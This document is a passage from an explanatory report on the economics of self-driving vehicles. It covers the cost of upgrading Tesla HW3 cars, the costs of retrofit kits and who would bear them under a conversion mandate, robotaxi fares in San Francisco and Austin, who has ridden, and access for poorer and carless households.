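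As a stopgap, Tesla made a smaller network that can run on the slower computer. Ashok Elluswamy called it a "distilled" version of Tesla's software, which generally means a small network trained to copy a larger one. Tesla began sending this driver-assistance software, FSD V14 Lite, to HW3 cars in the summer of 2026. HW4 cars have since received version 15, which Musk has neither promised for HW3 nor ruled out.

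#### How many cars, and how to convert them

Most estimates put the number of HW3 cars at about 4 million. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) put it at 3.5 million, or 40 percent of all Teslas on the road. Far fewer owners have a claim to an upgrade, because only about 300,000 bought FSD, according to an estimate that WinFuture reported.

In April, Musk offered FSD buyers either a discount on trading in their car for one with HW4 or a replacement of its computer and cameras. He said that service centers would be too slow at replacing the parts and that Tesla would need "micro-factories," small production lines in major metropolitan areas. He thought it would eventually make sense to convert every HW3 car so that it could join the Robotaxi fleet.

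If Tesla opened 20 workshops and each converted 50 cars a day, 250 days a year, they would finish the cars of the 300,000 FSD buyers in about 14 months. Converting all 4 million cars would take 16 years, by which time many would have been scrapped.

By July the plan had become vaguer. When asked on an earnings call whether Tesla still intended to upgrade the cars, Musk said it would be "financially sensible at some point," but gave no date or price. He now wanted to skip HW4 and install a later computer, either an improved version due around the middle of 2027 or the more powerful AI5. The first AI5 chips would go to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. WinFuture has since reported that memory-bandwidth problems led Tesla to drop AI4.5, an intermediate chip that had seemed the most likely replacement. The AI5 and AI6 chips reportedly draw so much power that they could shorten a car's range.

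Michal Gapinski, a Tesla owner in Poland, announced in August that a 2022 Model 3 had received the HW4 computer. The cameras looked like the main obstacle because, as Electrek noted, HW4 boards have different camera connectors from HW3. *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Sina Auto (新浪汽车), reported that adapters solved this and that the original camera cables could stay. All the cameras had to be replaced, since HW3 uses 1.2-megapixel cameras and HW4 uses 5-megapixel ones. The job also involved some hacking of the car's control software. Stumpf's *One Owner Just Did What Tesla Couldn't* reported that it took very few parts.

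At the time of the announcement, the car could drive normally and the first new camera was working. That is good evidence that the parts fit, and it suggests that Axios was too pessimistic in calling the upgrade a "quasi-rebuild", at least for this model. It doesn't show that the converted car can run the full HW4 software reliably. A hobbyist also doesn't have to guarantee the work for years or take responsibility for a crash.

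Unnamed analysts cited in the same Chinese article estimated that Tesla could charge $3,000 to $5,000 per conversion. At those prices, converting the 300,000 cars whose owners bought FSD would cost $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion. If those owners each paid $8,000 for FSD, near the low end of past prices, Tesla took in $2.4 billion. Converting all 4 million cars would cost $12 billion to $20 billion, compared with the $25 billion or more that Tesla expected to invest across its whole business in 2026.

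#### An offer without terms

On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped the question of when owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free and when the company would provide a clear plan. The question ranked fifth, with 557 votes from shareholders holding 652,900 shares. Lambert found that Tesla answered lower-ranked questions, including one outside the top ten, and that no analyst on the call raised the matter.

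On December 3, Musk told a shareholder that FSD buyers with HW3 cars could move the software to a new car and receive a discount. He gave no amount, starting date or conditions, and no news of the workshops, according to 新浪汽车's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026). Hale (2026) noted in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* that Tesla's website still described the transfer program as closed two days later. Owners have reason to wait for the written terms, since Tesla narrowed an earlier transfer offer after some Cybertruck buyers had placed their orders.

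The offer helps only people who can buy a new Tesla, and even they will get a car they still have to supervise. Someone who bought FSD with a Model 3 in 2020 and now has less money gets nothing unless they replace a car that still runs. The next owner of a traded-in car gets the old computer, with no prospect of an upgrade.

Some Tesla owners are seeking refunds for FSD and compensation for the lower value of their cars. Their campaign, organized in the Netherlands, had about 9,500 verified participants from 42 countries, WinFuture reported. Musk's explanation about the faulty chip could help them, because a court may treat a hardware defect differently from a wrong guess about how much computing power self-driving would need. Tesla responded to an earlier set of lawsuits by telling owners to "be patient," according to Electrek.

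### When a $5,000 kit is worth buying

Suppose Tesla or another company solves these problems and sells a kit that makes a car driverless for $5,000, the top of the analysts' range. A household fits it to a car worth $8,000 that should last another five years. The kit will be worth nothing when the car is scrapped, so it costs $1,000 a year, or 8.3 cents a mile at 12,000 miles a year.

The household would get back the time it now spends driving. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, 12,000 miles take 400 hours, so the kit costs $2.50 for each hour of driving it saves. Anyone who would pay more than that to read or sleep instead of driving would gain by buying the kit.

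Software fees could more than double the cost. The table adds a fee of $99 a month, the current price of Tesla's driver assistance, and shows how much the cost depends on the car's remaining life.

| Years the car has left | Kit per year | Kit and software per year | Cost per hour of driving saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | $2,500 | $3,688 | $9.22 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $2,188 | $5.47 |
| 10 | $500 | $1,688 | $4.22 |
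| 15 | $333 | $1,521 | $3.80 |

The owner of an old car must therefore value the time more highly than the owner of a new one for the same kit to be worth buying, although people with old cars usually have less to spend. They also carry more risk, because if the transmission fails after two years and isn't worth repairing, they lose the $5,000 kit along with the car. Ordinary insurance may not cover the kit after a crash unless the owner has declared it and pays extra.

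Borrowing $5,000 for the kit over five years at 14 percent adds nearly $2,000 in interest, which raises the annual cost from $1,000 to about $1,400. Households in the lowest income fifth spend about $1,600 a year on buying vehicles, so the loan payments would take most of that budget.

The household could also sell the car and put the $8,000 and the $5,000 toward a newer one with the equipment already built in. Converting the old car commits $13,000 to five years of use, or $2,600 a year. A factory-equipped car with eight years left would cost the same per year at $20,800. If such cars sell for less, replacing the old one is cheaper, as long as the household can borrow the difference. Conversion makes most sense while factory-equipped cars are scarce and expensive, but kits are also likely to cost the most then.

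Someone who can no longer drive could convert a car or take taxis. The kit and software cost $2,188 a year, enough for about two $20 taxi rides a week. An older person who already owns a sound car and goes out every day could benefit from converting it. Someone who goes out once a week would save money by selling the car and taking taxis.

A driver assistance kit frees almost none of those 400 hours. At $999, it costs about $200 a year over five years, and the owner has to decide whether a less tiring drive is worth that.

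### Who would pay if the law required conversion?

So far, owners can decline to convert their cars. That would change if a government restricted human driving or made owners fit driverless equipment. Musk suggested in 2015 that the public might one day outlaw human driving if driverless cars became safer, though he said he hoped it wouldn't. As of early December 2026, no national government is known to be proposing to ban human driving or require owners to convert existing cars.

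Requiring owners to convert their existing cars would break with how the United States has regulated car safety. Federal rules made seat belts standard in new cars from 1968 and airbags from the 1998 model year, but did not make owners add either to older cars. NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking also applies to new light vehicles, and most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The 1966 law behind these standards covers vehicles only up to their first sale to a customer, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before regulators could order the conversion of private cars.

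Commercial trucks have had less protection from retrofit rules. In 1999, federal regulators ordered trucking companies to put reflective material on trailers built before December 1993, even though the trailers had been legal when new. From December 2017, most long-distance truckers had to install electronic devices that record their driving hours. Trucks with engines from before 2000 were exempt, largely because those engines often can't supply the data. In both cases the operators paid, including truckers who owned a single vehicle. But reflective tape and a logging device cost hundreds of dollars at most, while a driverless conversion would cost thousands.

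If private owners had to pay $5,000 each to convert their cars, people with the cheapest cars would lose the largest share of their cars' value. An owner might convert an $8,000 car, but few people would spend $5,000 to keep a $3,000 car on the road. Selling before the deadline wouldn't help much, because buyers would offer less as soon as they expected the rule. The $8,000 car could fall to around $3,000, and the $3,000 car could be worth little more than scrap. Cars that already had the equipment would probably rise in price, which would benefit their owners, who tend to be richer.

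Governments could make manufacturers pay instead. American carmakers already have to repair safety defects free of charge in cars up to 15 years old. The recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal at passengers, covered about 67 million airbags in the United States. Millions of them were still in use years after the recall began, partly because old cars change hands and carmakers lose track of the owners.

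The legal case for making manufacturers pay is weak for most cars, however. A 2015 Toyota is not defective for needing a driver, because Toyota sold it as a car that needs one. The case against Tesla is stronger, because it charged customers for a capability that HW3 cars don't have.

Manufacturers would also pass on as much of the bill as they could. The United States has about 290 million cars and light trucks, so converting all of them at $5,000 each would cost $1.45 trillion. If carmakers recovered that over ten years from sales of 16 million vehicles a year, each new vehicle would cost about $9,000 more. The actual increase would be lower, because many old cars would be scrapped before they were converted. But higher prices would lead people to keep their current cars longer, leaving fewer good used ones for everyone else.

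If taxpayers covered the cost, the government could limit its help to those who need it most. The lowest-income fifth has about 27 million households with an average of one vehicle each, so full $5,000 grants for them would cost about $135 billion. The grants would reach more of the people who drive the oldest cars if they could spend the money on a used car or on rides instead of a conversion. In 2009, the federal "cash for clunkers" program gave people $3,500 or $4,500 for an old vehicle only if they bought or leased a new one, so many drivers of the oldest cars couldn't use it.

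A government might restrict human driving only on certain roads or at certain times, or charge for it, as London charges for older vans. People with other routes or good public transport could mostly avoid the restriction or charge, but a cleaner who drives across the city at 4 a.m. could not. Exempting existing cars, as the seat belt rules did, would spare the cleaner, but the switch to driverless vehicles would then not be complete until the old cars had left the road.

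## Robotaxi fares and who rides

Robotaxi passengers don't have to buy a driverless car or convert an old one. The robotaxi company buys the car, and passengers pay for it through their fares unless investors cover the shortfall. In San Francisco, Waymo has charged more on average than Uber and Lyft, even though it has no drivers to pay.

### What a fare has to cover

An Uber or Lyft driver usually pays for the car, fuel and cleaning out of what they earn from the app. A robotaxi company has no driver to pay but takes over these costs. It also needs sensors, computers, remote staff and depots where workers charge, clean and repair the cars.

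Waymo's main vehicle has been the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric SUV. Morgan Stanley estimates that the I-PACE costs about $200,000 with its driverless equipment and that its replacement, a Chinese-built van called the Ojai, costs about $125,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*.

The Ojai may become much cheaper than that. Waymo aims to spend less than $20,000 per vehicle on the driving hardware, according to newmobility.news' *Waymo starts free ride-hailing with new Ojai robotaxi* (2026). Morgan Stanley allowed about $85,000 for the equipment, according to Molla's *What Waymo’s new van means for Tesla*. A similar van without the equipment sells for around $38,000, so the van and Waymo's target for the hardware would total less than $58,000. Waymo may not have reached its target yet, and it also has to pay for installation and an import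 tariff.

Few passengers ride in Waymo's Ojai robotaxi so far. Waymo had about 300 Ojais in commercial service in August 2026, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). Asplund's *Booking.com of robotaxi* put Waymo's whole fleet at about 4,000 cars.

Tesla spends much less per car than Waymo because it adapts its own mass-produced models and relies on cameras, without adding laser sensors as Waymo does. In January 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated the cost at $36,000 for a Tesla robotaxi and $25,000 for the Cybercab. The first Cybercabs joined Tesla's Austin fleet in September, as Jewiss (2026) reported in *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*.

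The Chinese technology company Baidu has a similarly cheap car, the RT6. Its chief executive, Robin Li, gave the price as "under $30,000" in late 2024, according to OODA Loop's *Baidu’s supercheap robotaxis should scare the hell out of the US*. AutoTechInsight's *Baidu reduces Apollo RT6 production cost, advancing in autonomous vehicle market* put the production cost at 250,000 yuan, or about $34,500.

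Waymo's 4,000 cars give about 500,000 rides a week, or about 125 per car. At that rate, a car that lasts five years gives 32,500 rides. The table divides the cost of each vehicle by 32,500, excluding interest and resale value.

| Vehicle | Estimated cost | Cost per ride |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waymo Jaguar | $200,000 | $6.15 |
| Waymo Ojai | $125,000 | $3.85 |
| Tesla robotaxi | $36,000 | $1.11 |
| Baidu RT6 | $30,000 | $0.92 |

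Empty miles raise these figures by wearing the cars out sooner. If they cut a Jaguar's life from five years to four, the car costs $7.69 per ride.

Public figures for remote staff, depots and cleaning are much scarcer. Suppose these, plus electricity and insurance, cost $100 a day per car. At 125 rides a week, that adds $5.60 to each ride, for a total of $11.75 in a Jaguar and $6.71 in a Tesla. A human driver who needs $25 an hour to cover pay and car costs, and completes two rides an hour, costs $12.50 a ride. On these illustrative figures, removing the driver saves only 75 cents a ride with a Jaguar, but $5.79, or almost half the cost, with a $36,000 Tesla.

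Robotaxis also cost money when nobody wants a ride. Demand at the busiest time of day is about four times as high as at the quietest, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Human drivers can log off when demand falls, but Waymo's cars keep losing value. Asplund estimated that Waymo uses 35 percent of its fleet's capacity and hopes to reach 55 percent or more. At 55 percent, the Jaguar's cost per ride would fall from $6.15 to $3.92.

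Fares cover only a small fraction of Waymo's spending. Asplund estimated its revenue in February 2026 at $355 million a year, or nearly $14 a ride, and its cash losses at more than $5 billion a year, or about $190 a ride. Much of that money presumably goes to developing the technology and opening new cities, so the loss per ride should shrink as the service grows.

### Two studies of San Francisco fares

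The best fare data come from Obi, an app that compares ride prices. From March 25 to April 25, 2025, it collected nearly 90,000 quotes from Waymo, Uber and Lyft in San Francisco and compared requests for the same routes at the same times. CleanTechnica's *A Waymo Costs More, But People Love It* reported average prices of $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo cost 31 percent more than Uber and 41 percent more than Lyft.

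The difference between Waymo's fares and its competitors' grew when demand was highest, to about $9.50 over Uber and $11 over Lyft. High fares at busy times bring more human drivers onto the road, which limits how far Uber and Lyft prices rise. Waymo has a fixed number of cars and can't add more for the evening rush.

Obi repeated the study from November 27, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and included Tesla. In *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*, Molla reports a sample of more than 94,000 simulated ride requests. The second study covered the South Bay as well as San Francisco, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*.

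| Service | Average fare, spring 2025 | Average fare, winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | −3.6% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | +12.1% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7.1% |
| Tesla | not included | $8.17 | |

By winter, Waymo cost 12.7 percent more than Uber and 27.3 percent more than Lyft. The gap with Uber had narrowed by $2.63 since the spring, as Waymo's fares fell by 74 cents and Uber's rose by $1.89. Passengers who switched from Uber to Waymo because of the narrower gap still paid more than they had paid Uber in the spring. Some of the change may reflect holiday demand and the second study's wider area.

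Obi (2026) put the median fare, with half of fares above it and half below, at $17.25 for Waymo, $14.94 for Uber, $12.99 for Lyft and $7.39 for Tesla. The median is about $2.50 below the average for Waymo, Uber and Lyft, and about 80 cents below it for Tesla, because a few expensive trips pull up the averages.

Obi's figures are quoted fares, so they leave out tips. A passenger who tips an Uber driver 15 percent on the average winter fare pays $20.09, which is 40 cents more than the average Waymo fare. Passengers who tip little or nothing still pay less with Uber.

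Passengers can also pay much more or less than the average fare. CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* cites a Consumer Reports study that found Uber and Lyft charge widely different prices for nearly identical rides. Someone who checks several apps before each trip can pay much less than the average.

### Prices set to win customers

Tesla's $8.17 fare was less than half the average Uber fare, but each car carried a safety driver. If the driver earned $20 an hour and the car gave two rides an hour, wages alone would come to $10 a ride. Tesla was probably subsidizing its fares to attract customers, as Axios noted, much as Uber and Lyft did in their early years.

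Passengers waited nearly 16 minutes on average for a Tesla, compared with three to six minutes for the other services. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area, and Waymo had around 1,000.

Tesla's fares in Austin show how quickly an introductory price can end. When the service began in June 2025, passengers paid a flat $4.20, which later rose to $6.90. Tesla then charged by distance, and on March 7, 2026, it raised the price of a five-mile trip from $6 to $8.25, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Robotaxi Prices Jump in Austin* (2026). It had about 89 cars in the city at the time, and passengers were waiting 10 to 15 minutes.

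Within ten days, Tesla had changed the formula again, to $3.00 plus $1.40 a mile, as The Driven reported in *Tesla lifts Robotaxi prices by up to 40 pct* (2026). The same five-mile trip now cost $10, 67 percent more than at the start of the month. Tesla charged less in Dallas, a newer market, where the introductory fare was $3.25 plus $1.00 a mile, according to FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas*.

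These increases came before Tesla had removed most of its safety monitors. In April, only about a dozen of its more than 40 robotaxis in Austin were fully driverless, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026). Houston had two cars. With so few cars, a low fare attracts more passengers than the service can carry, and a higher fare shortens the wait.

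Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, planned to start charging for its previously free rides in Las Vegas on August 10, 2026, at fares similar to those of the "comfort" service on other apps. That service typically costs 20 to 40 percent more than a standard ride, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

A company with cheap cars and no monitors could still keep fares low. With the illustrative costs above, a ride in a $36,000 Tesla costs the company $6.71, so it could profitably charge $8.17. But if passengers' main alternative was a $15 Lyft, the company could charge $14 and fill its cars. Passengers will get most of the savings only if several robotaxi companies compete in the same city. Musk has said that a Robotaxi ride will eventually cost about as much as a bus ticket, but Tesla's $3.00 base fare in Austin was already more than many bus fares.

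### The cost of a five-day commute

A person who lives five miles from work and commutes five days a week, 50 weeks a year, makes 500 one-way trips. The table compares what those trips would cost.

The Waymo and Uber rows use Obi's winter averages, and the Tesla row uses the March 2026 fare in Austin. The old car costs $4,300 a year, roughly what households in the lowest income fifth spend on running a vehicle, and the bus pass is assumed to cost $80 a month. The last column shows how long someone earning $15 an hour before tax would have to work to pay for a week's travel.

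| Commute | Cost per working week | Cost per year | Hours of work per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waymo | $197 | $9,845 | 13.1 |
| Uber | $175 | $8,735 | 11.6 |
| Tesla robotaxi | $100 | $5,000 | 6.7 |
| Old car | $86 | $4,300 | 5.7 |
| Bus pass | $19 | $960 | 1.3 |

The real cost of commuting by Waymo would probably be higher. At Asplund's figure of $5.70 per kilometer, $19.69 pays for only about two miles. Commuters also travel when demand is highest, and Obi's first study found that Waymo's fares rise most at those times.

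The old car's $4,300 also covers trips to the shops, school and the doctor. If the owner drives 12,000 miles a year, the commute uses about $280 of fuel, and most of the other costs stay the same whether or not they drive to work. Commuting by robotaxi therefore makes financial sense only for people who can give up the car. For robotaxis to match the car's cost over 500 commuting trips and 300 others, the average fare would have to fall to about $5.40.

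Part-time workers could already save money at Tesla's Austin fare. At $10 a ride, someone who goes to work two days a week would spend $2,000 a year on commuting. A car costs $4,300 a year, so the difference would cover another 230 rides, or more than four a week. To save this money, they would have to live and work inside the service area and be able to tolerate a wait. A full-time commuter who waited 16 minutes for each of ten rides would wait two hours and 40 minutes a week.

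Sharing rides could cut the cost further. Two strangers who split a $10 fare would each pay $50 a week, well below the cost of the old car. But Batur and Pendyala found that only 16 percent of American adults would feel comfortable sharing a driverless ride with strangers, compared with 25 percent who would feel comfortable riding alone. People who can't afford to ride alone might get used to sharing, as bus passengers do.

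Waymo's discounts don't do much for daily commuters. Since September 2026, it has given passengers $2.85 back when they combine a ride with public transport (Dow, *Waymo riders can now get $2.85 back*, 2026). A commuter who took ten such rides a week would save $28.50, but would still pay the rest of each Waymo fare plus the bus or train fare. The company also launched a $30-a-month membership in June, which Miller thought offered little for the money (*Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal*, 2026).

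### Who has taken a ride

In Batur and Pendyala's national survey, the Transportation Heartbeat of America, riding rates differed even more by education than by income, where the difference was nearly fourfold. About 18 percent of people with a graduate degree had taken a ride, compared with 3 percent of those with some college or an associate degree.

Age made the biggest difference. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8 percent had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 1.1 percent of those 65 and older. So far, the service has reached very few of the older people who might most need it. Men were two and a half times as likely as women to have taken a ride.

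Survey respondents reported whether they had ever ridden in a self-driving car. A tourist who took one ride in Phoenix counts the same as a San Franciscan who rides every day, so the figures don't measure how much each group relies on the service.

In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, 5 percent had used a driverless service in the previous year and 28 percent had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines*. The survey ran from February 20 to May 10, 2026, when Waymo was the only driverless service in the county.

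Younger adults and people with a bachelor's degree were more likely to have used a driverless service, even after the researchers accounted for household income and other characteristics. Black and non-Hispanic white residents were also more likely to have used one than residents of other groups. Since 5 percent of the sample is only about 64 people, the survey can't measure differences between groups very precisely.

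Some women may value driverless rides because they feel safer in them. In the same survey, 21 percent of women considered driverless services safe from harassment or crime, while 13 percent said this of services with drivers. Men rated the two almost equally. A woman who finishes work at midnight might reasonably pay a few dollars more to avoid riding with a driver she doesn't know.

### Price, place and habit

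Richer people may ride more because they can afford the fares, because they live where the service runs, or because they already take a lot of taxis. The surveys help narrow down these explanations but can't fully separate them.

Where people live could account for a large part of the national gap. Suppose 40 percent of the highest-income households live in cities with robotaxis, compared with 20 percent of the lowest-income ones. If everyone in those cities were equally likely to ride, people in the highest-income households would still be twice as likely to have ridden in a robotaxi as people in the lowest-income ones. The actual ratio is 3.7, so price and habit would have to explain the rest.

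The difference between men and women is harder to explain by place or price, because they live in the same cities and see the same fares. Women have lower incomes on average, but that is unlikely to explain a 2.5-fold gap. Batur and Pendyala suggest that the gap reflects wider differences in the use of ride-hailing apps.

The Los Angeles survey avoids differences between cities but not differences within the county, where Waymo serves only some areas. Education had an effect even after accounting for income, which suggests that something besides money matters, such as familiarity with new technology, office jobs in central areas or friends who have tried a robotaxi. This doesn't show that income has no effect. The researchers also found that users of driverless services closely resembled Uber and Lyft users.

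YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that Uber customers who tried Waymo were already riding more often than those who didn't. The company used emailed receipts to follow established Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compared 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never used Waymo. In the first half of 2025, before trying Waymo, the 268 averaged 18.6 Uber trips each, 72 percent more than the other group.

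Everyone in that comparison lived in a region with Waymo service and already used Uber, so the difference doesn't come from where Waymo operates. But habit partly depends on price. People who can't afford a $17 Uber don't get used to ordering one, so they will be slower to try Waymo even if the fares become equal. The cost of taxis in general probably keeps more poor people away than the extra $2 or so that Waymo charges over Uber.

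New Waymo customers' total trips with Uber, Lyft and Waymo also rose, from 22.8 in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 in the first half of 2026, while the other group's total fell from 12.9 to 11.4. Uber trips fell by almost the same percentage in both groups, so there is no sign that Waymo was replacing Uber among these early customers. These customers chose to try Waymo, so the increase in their trips may have had other causes, such as a new job or a more active social life.

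Even these unusually heavy users took only about one ride a week across all three services. A five-day commuter would take ten.

### Can services with human drivers stay cheaper?

If robotaxis can't undercut human drivers, they will do little to help people who can't afford taxis now. Daehoon Noh, Tunay Tunca and Yi Xu at the University of Maryland compared the business models of robotaxi companies and platforms such as Uber that use human drivers. They concluded that the platforms keep the advantage unless robotaxi companies achieve very large cost savings, which they had not done by June 2026, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026).

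The platforms' main advantage is being able to change the number of cars on the road without buying any. More drivers log on when Uber raises their share of each fare, and fewer do when it lowers it. Waymo has to buy enough cars in advance and bears the loss if passengers don't come. In a price war, Uber loses some revenue, while Waymo may never recover what it spent on cars. Tunca cites General Motors' withdrawal from its Cruise robotaxi business as an example.

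Passengers don't necessarily gain from such a price war. The researchers argue that low fares attract people who would have traveled some other way, which adds to congestion and makes everyone wait longer. A low-income passenger might still prefer a cheaper ride with a longer wait, if the wait doesn't make them late for work.

Uber's drivers bear most of the cost of its flexibility because they get no fares while they wait. Drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to a Gridwise analysis that Tidmarsh (2026) covered in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*.

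The strongest reply to the Maryland argument is that the large savings may come soon. Over five years, a $200,000 Jaguar loses about $110 in value each day, whether or not it carries anyone, while a $36,000 car loses about $20. A company with the cheaper cars could afford to keep extra ones for the evening rush and leave them parked the rest of the day, which would remove much of Uber's advantage.

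By Asplund's estimates, Waymo could recover the price of a car much sooner if it bought cheaper cars and used them more. Direct costs take about 40 percent of its fares. Spread over 4,000 cars, its $355 million in revenue comes to about $89,000 per car a year, or roughly $53,000 after those costs. At that rate, a Jaguar at Asplund's price of $175,000 would take more than three years to pay for itself. If Waymo bought cars for $50,000 and raised their use from 35 to 55 percent, each would pay for itself in about seven months. Neither payback period accounts for the cost of developing the software, and Waymo has yet to show that it can buy cars so cheaply or keep them so busy.

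The two models could also work together, with robotaxis carrying the steady demand through the day and human drivers logging on for the busiest hours. Uber has signed more than 25 partnerships with self-driving companies, including Waymo, and takes a commission on the rides they give through its app. It could therefore stay profitable even if most of its human drivers lose their work.

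## Poorer neighborhoods, households without cars, and public transport

Low robotaxi fares don't help people who live outside the service area or have no way to order a ride. Companies have started service in busy central districts, where many people can already choose between buses, trains and taxis. Poorer people elsewhere may get robotaxis late or not at all, and they would be worse off if their bus service shrank in the meantime.

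### How a company chooses where to run

California's rules now do little to limit where Waymo operates. The state allows it to carry passengers across roughly 40,000 square miles with 25 million residents, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Waymo serves only a small part of that area.

Before opening a new area, a robotaxi company has to map the streets, test its cars and find depots where staff can charge and clean them. It recovers the cost of this work faster where people order a lot of rides. Cars in busy areas are also closer to their next passenger. A car might drive one mile to a pickup in a busy district and four miles in a quiet suburb. If both passengers then travel four miles for the same fare, the suburban car has driven 60 percent farther.

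Waymo's expansion in Los Angeles fits this pattern. Waymo (2022) listed Downtown, Miracle Mile, Koreatown, Santa Monica, Westwood and West Hollywood among the neighborhoods it had gotten to know before launching there. By June 2025 it had added areas including Echo Park, Silver Lake and Playa del Rey, expanding its Los Angeles service area to more than 120 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones* (2025). That is about 3 percent of the county's land, although much of the county is mountain or desert.

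LAist's *Waymos are everywhere in much of LA* reported that in 2026 Waymo still didn't serve the San Fernando Valley, the San Gabriel Valley, Southeast Los Angeles or most of the rest of Los Angeles County. The company has since expanded in Los Angeles, so it may now serve parts of these areas.

The areas left out include both wealthy and poor suburbs in the two valleys, as well as Southeast Los Angeles, which is mostly working-class. Koreatown, one of the city's poorer neighborhoods, was on Waymo's first list. Nobody appears to have published a reliable measure of how closely Waymo's current service areas track household income.

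Households without cars may benefit more from these service areas than poor households in general, because many of them live in dense central neighborhoods. A low-income family in an outlying suburb is more likely to own an old car and less likely to live where robotaxis operate.

Both ends of a trip also have to be inside the service area. If half of a region's homes and half of its jobs are inside, and people choose their jobs regardless of the boundary, robotaxis can serve only a quarter of commutes. Extending the area to 70 percent of homes and jobs would nearly double that share, to 49 percent.

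### Long trips without freeways

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars were still off the freeways on November 30 (Planetizen, 2026, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*).

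Most passengers probably notice little difference. According to Road to Autonomy, Waymo's average trip in California was only 3.9 miles in June 2026, during an earlier pause in freeway service that lasted from May until late July.

The pause matters much more to someone with a long commute. A 15-mile trip takes 18 minutes on a freeway at 50 miles an hour but 45 minutes on city streets at 20. A commuter who rides both ways loses 54 minutes a day. Each trip also occupies the robotaxi for two and a half times as long, which raises the company's cost per ride. Many people with these commutes have little money because, as the transit consultant Jarrett Walker points out, low-wage jobs are often far from homes those workers can afford.

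### Phones, bank cards and wheelchairs

Passengers must download Waymo's app to order a car, including in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, where the company opened its service to everyone in October 2026 (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). They therefore need a smartphone, a data connection and a way to pay without cash. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 90 percent of American adults had a smartphone, but only 79 percent of those in households earning less than $30,000 and 76 percent of those aged 65 or older.

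About 4 percent of American households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the share was much higher among the poorest. Some households without an account can use prepaid cards. A bus passenger with neither a phone nor a card can usually pay in coins.

Waymo's Jaguars can carry a folding wheelchair in the trunk, but someone who has to stay in their wheelchair needs a vehicle with a ramp. In several cities, Waymo has sent these passengers ramp-equipped vans with human drivers. They can get a ride through the app, but it still includes the cost of a driver. Older people who can walk to the curb but no longer drive have more to gain from driverless cars, as do blind people, who can ride alone.

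### Putting a dollar value on better access to work

Researchers have used computer models to estimate who would gain if robotaxis became widely available. Many of these models use the logsum, a measure of the combined value of all of a person's travel options.

The full cost of a trip is the fare plus the value of the traveler's time. For example, if a traveler values time at $12 an hour, a 50-minute bus ride with a $2 fare has a full cost of $12. A robotaxi ride with a $10 fare takes 25 minutes, including the wait, so its full cost is $15.

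A simple comparison would suggest that the robotaxi is worthless to this person, because the bus is $3 cheaper. But people don't make the same choice every day. Someone may be late, carrying shopping or worried about walking home in the dark. The logsum allows for this by giving every option some weight, with less weight for more expensive ones:

**Gain per trip = s × ln(total weight after ÷ total weight before), where each option's weight is e^(−full cost ÷ s)**

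Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and s is a dollar amount that measures how much people's choices vary for reasons outside the model. With s set to $5, the bus has a weight of 0.091 and the robotaxi 0.050. Adding the robotaxi raises the total weight from 0.091 to 0.141, which is worth $2.19 per trip.

The table shows the same calculation for other fares and for someone who also owns a car, with a full cost of $6 for the same trip.

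| Robotaxi fare | Gain per trip without a car | Gain per trip with a car |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $4 | $5.19 | $1.76 |
| $10 | $2.19 | $0.60 |
| $20 | $0.36 | $0.09 |

People without a car gain three to four times as much from driverless rides as car owners do, because their existing options are worse. The fare matters even more. A person without a car gains about 14 times as much at a $4 fare as at a $20 fare, so a model based on very low fares will almost always predict large benefits.

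Adding a new option can never lower the logsum, so losses appear only if the researcher also makes an existing option worse, for example by slowing traffic or cutting a bus route.

### Who gains in the job-access models

*Robo-Taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, Especially Among Low-Income Households* (Hyland and Ahmed, 2023) applied the logsum to a simulated population of workers in Southern California, including both the jobs people could take and how they would get there. The average worker gained about $500 a year, or $1 per trip for someone who makes 500 commuting trips. Low-income workers gained the most, followed by middle-income and then high-income workers. Workers in households without cars gained much more than car owners, and Black and Hispanic workers gained more than white and Asian workers.

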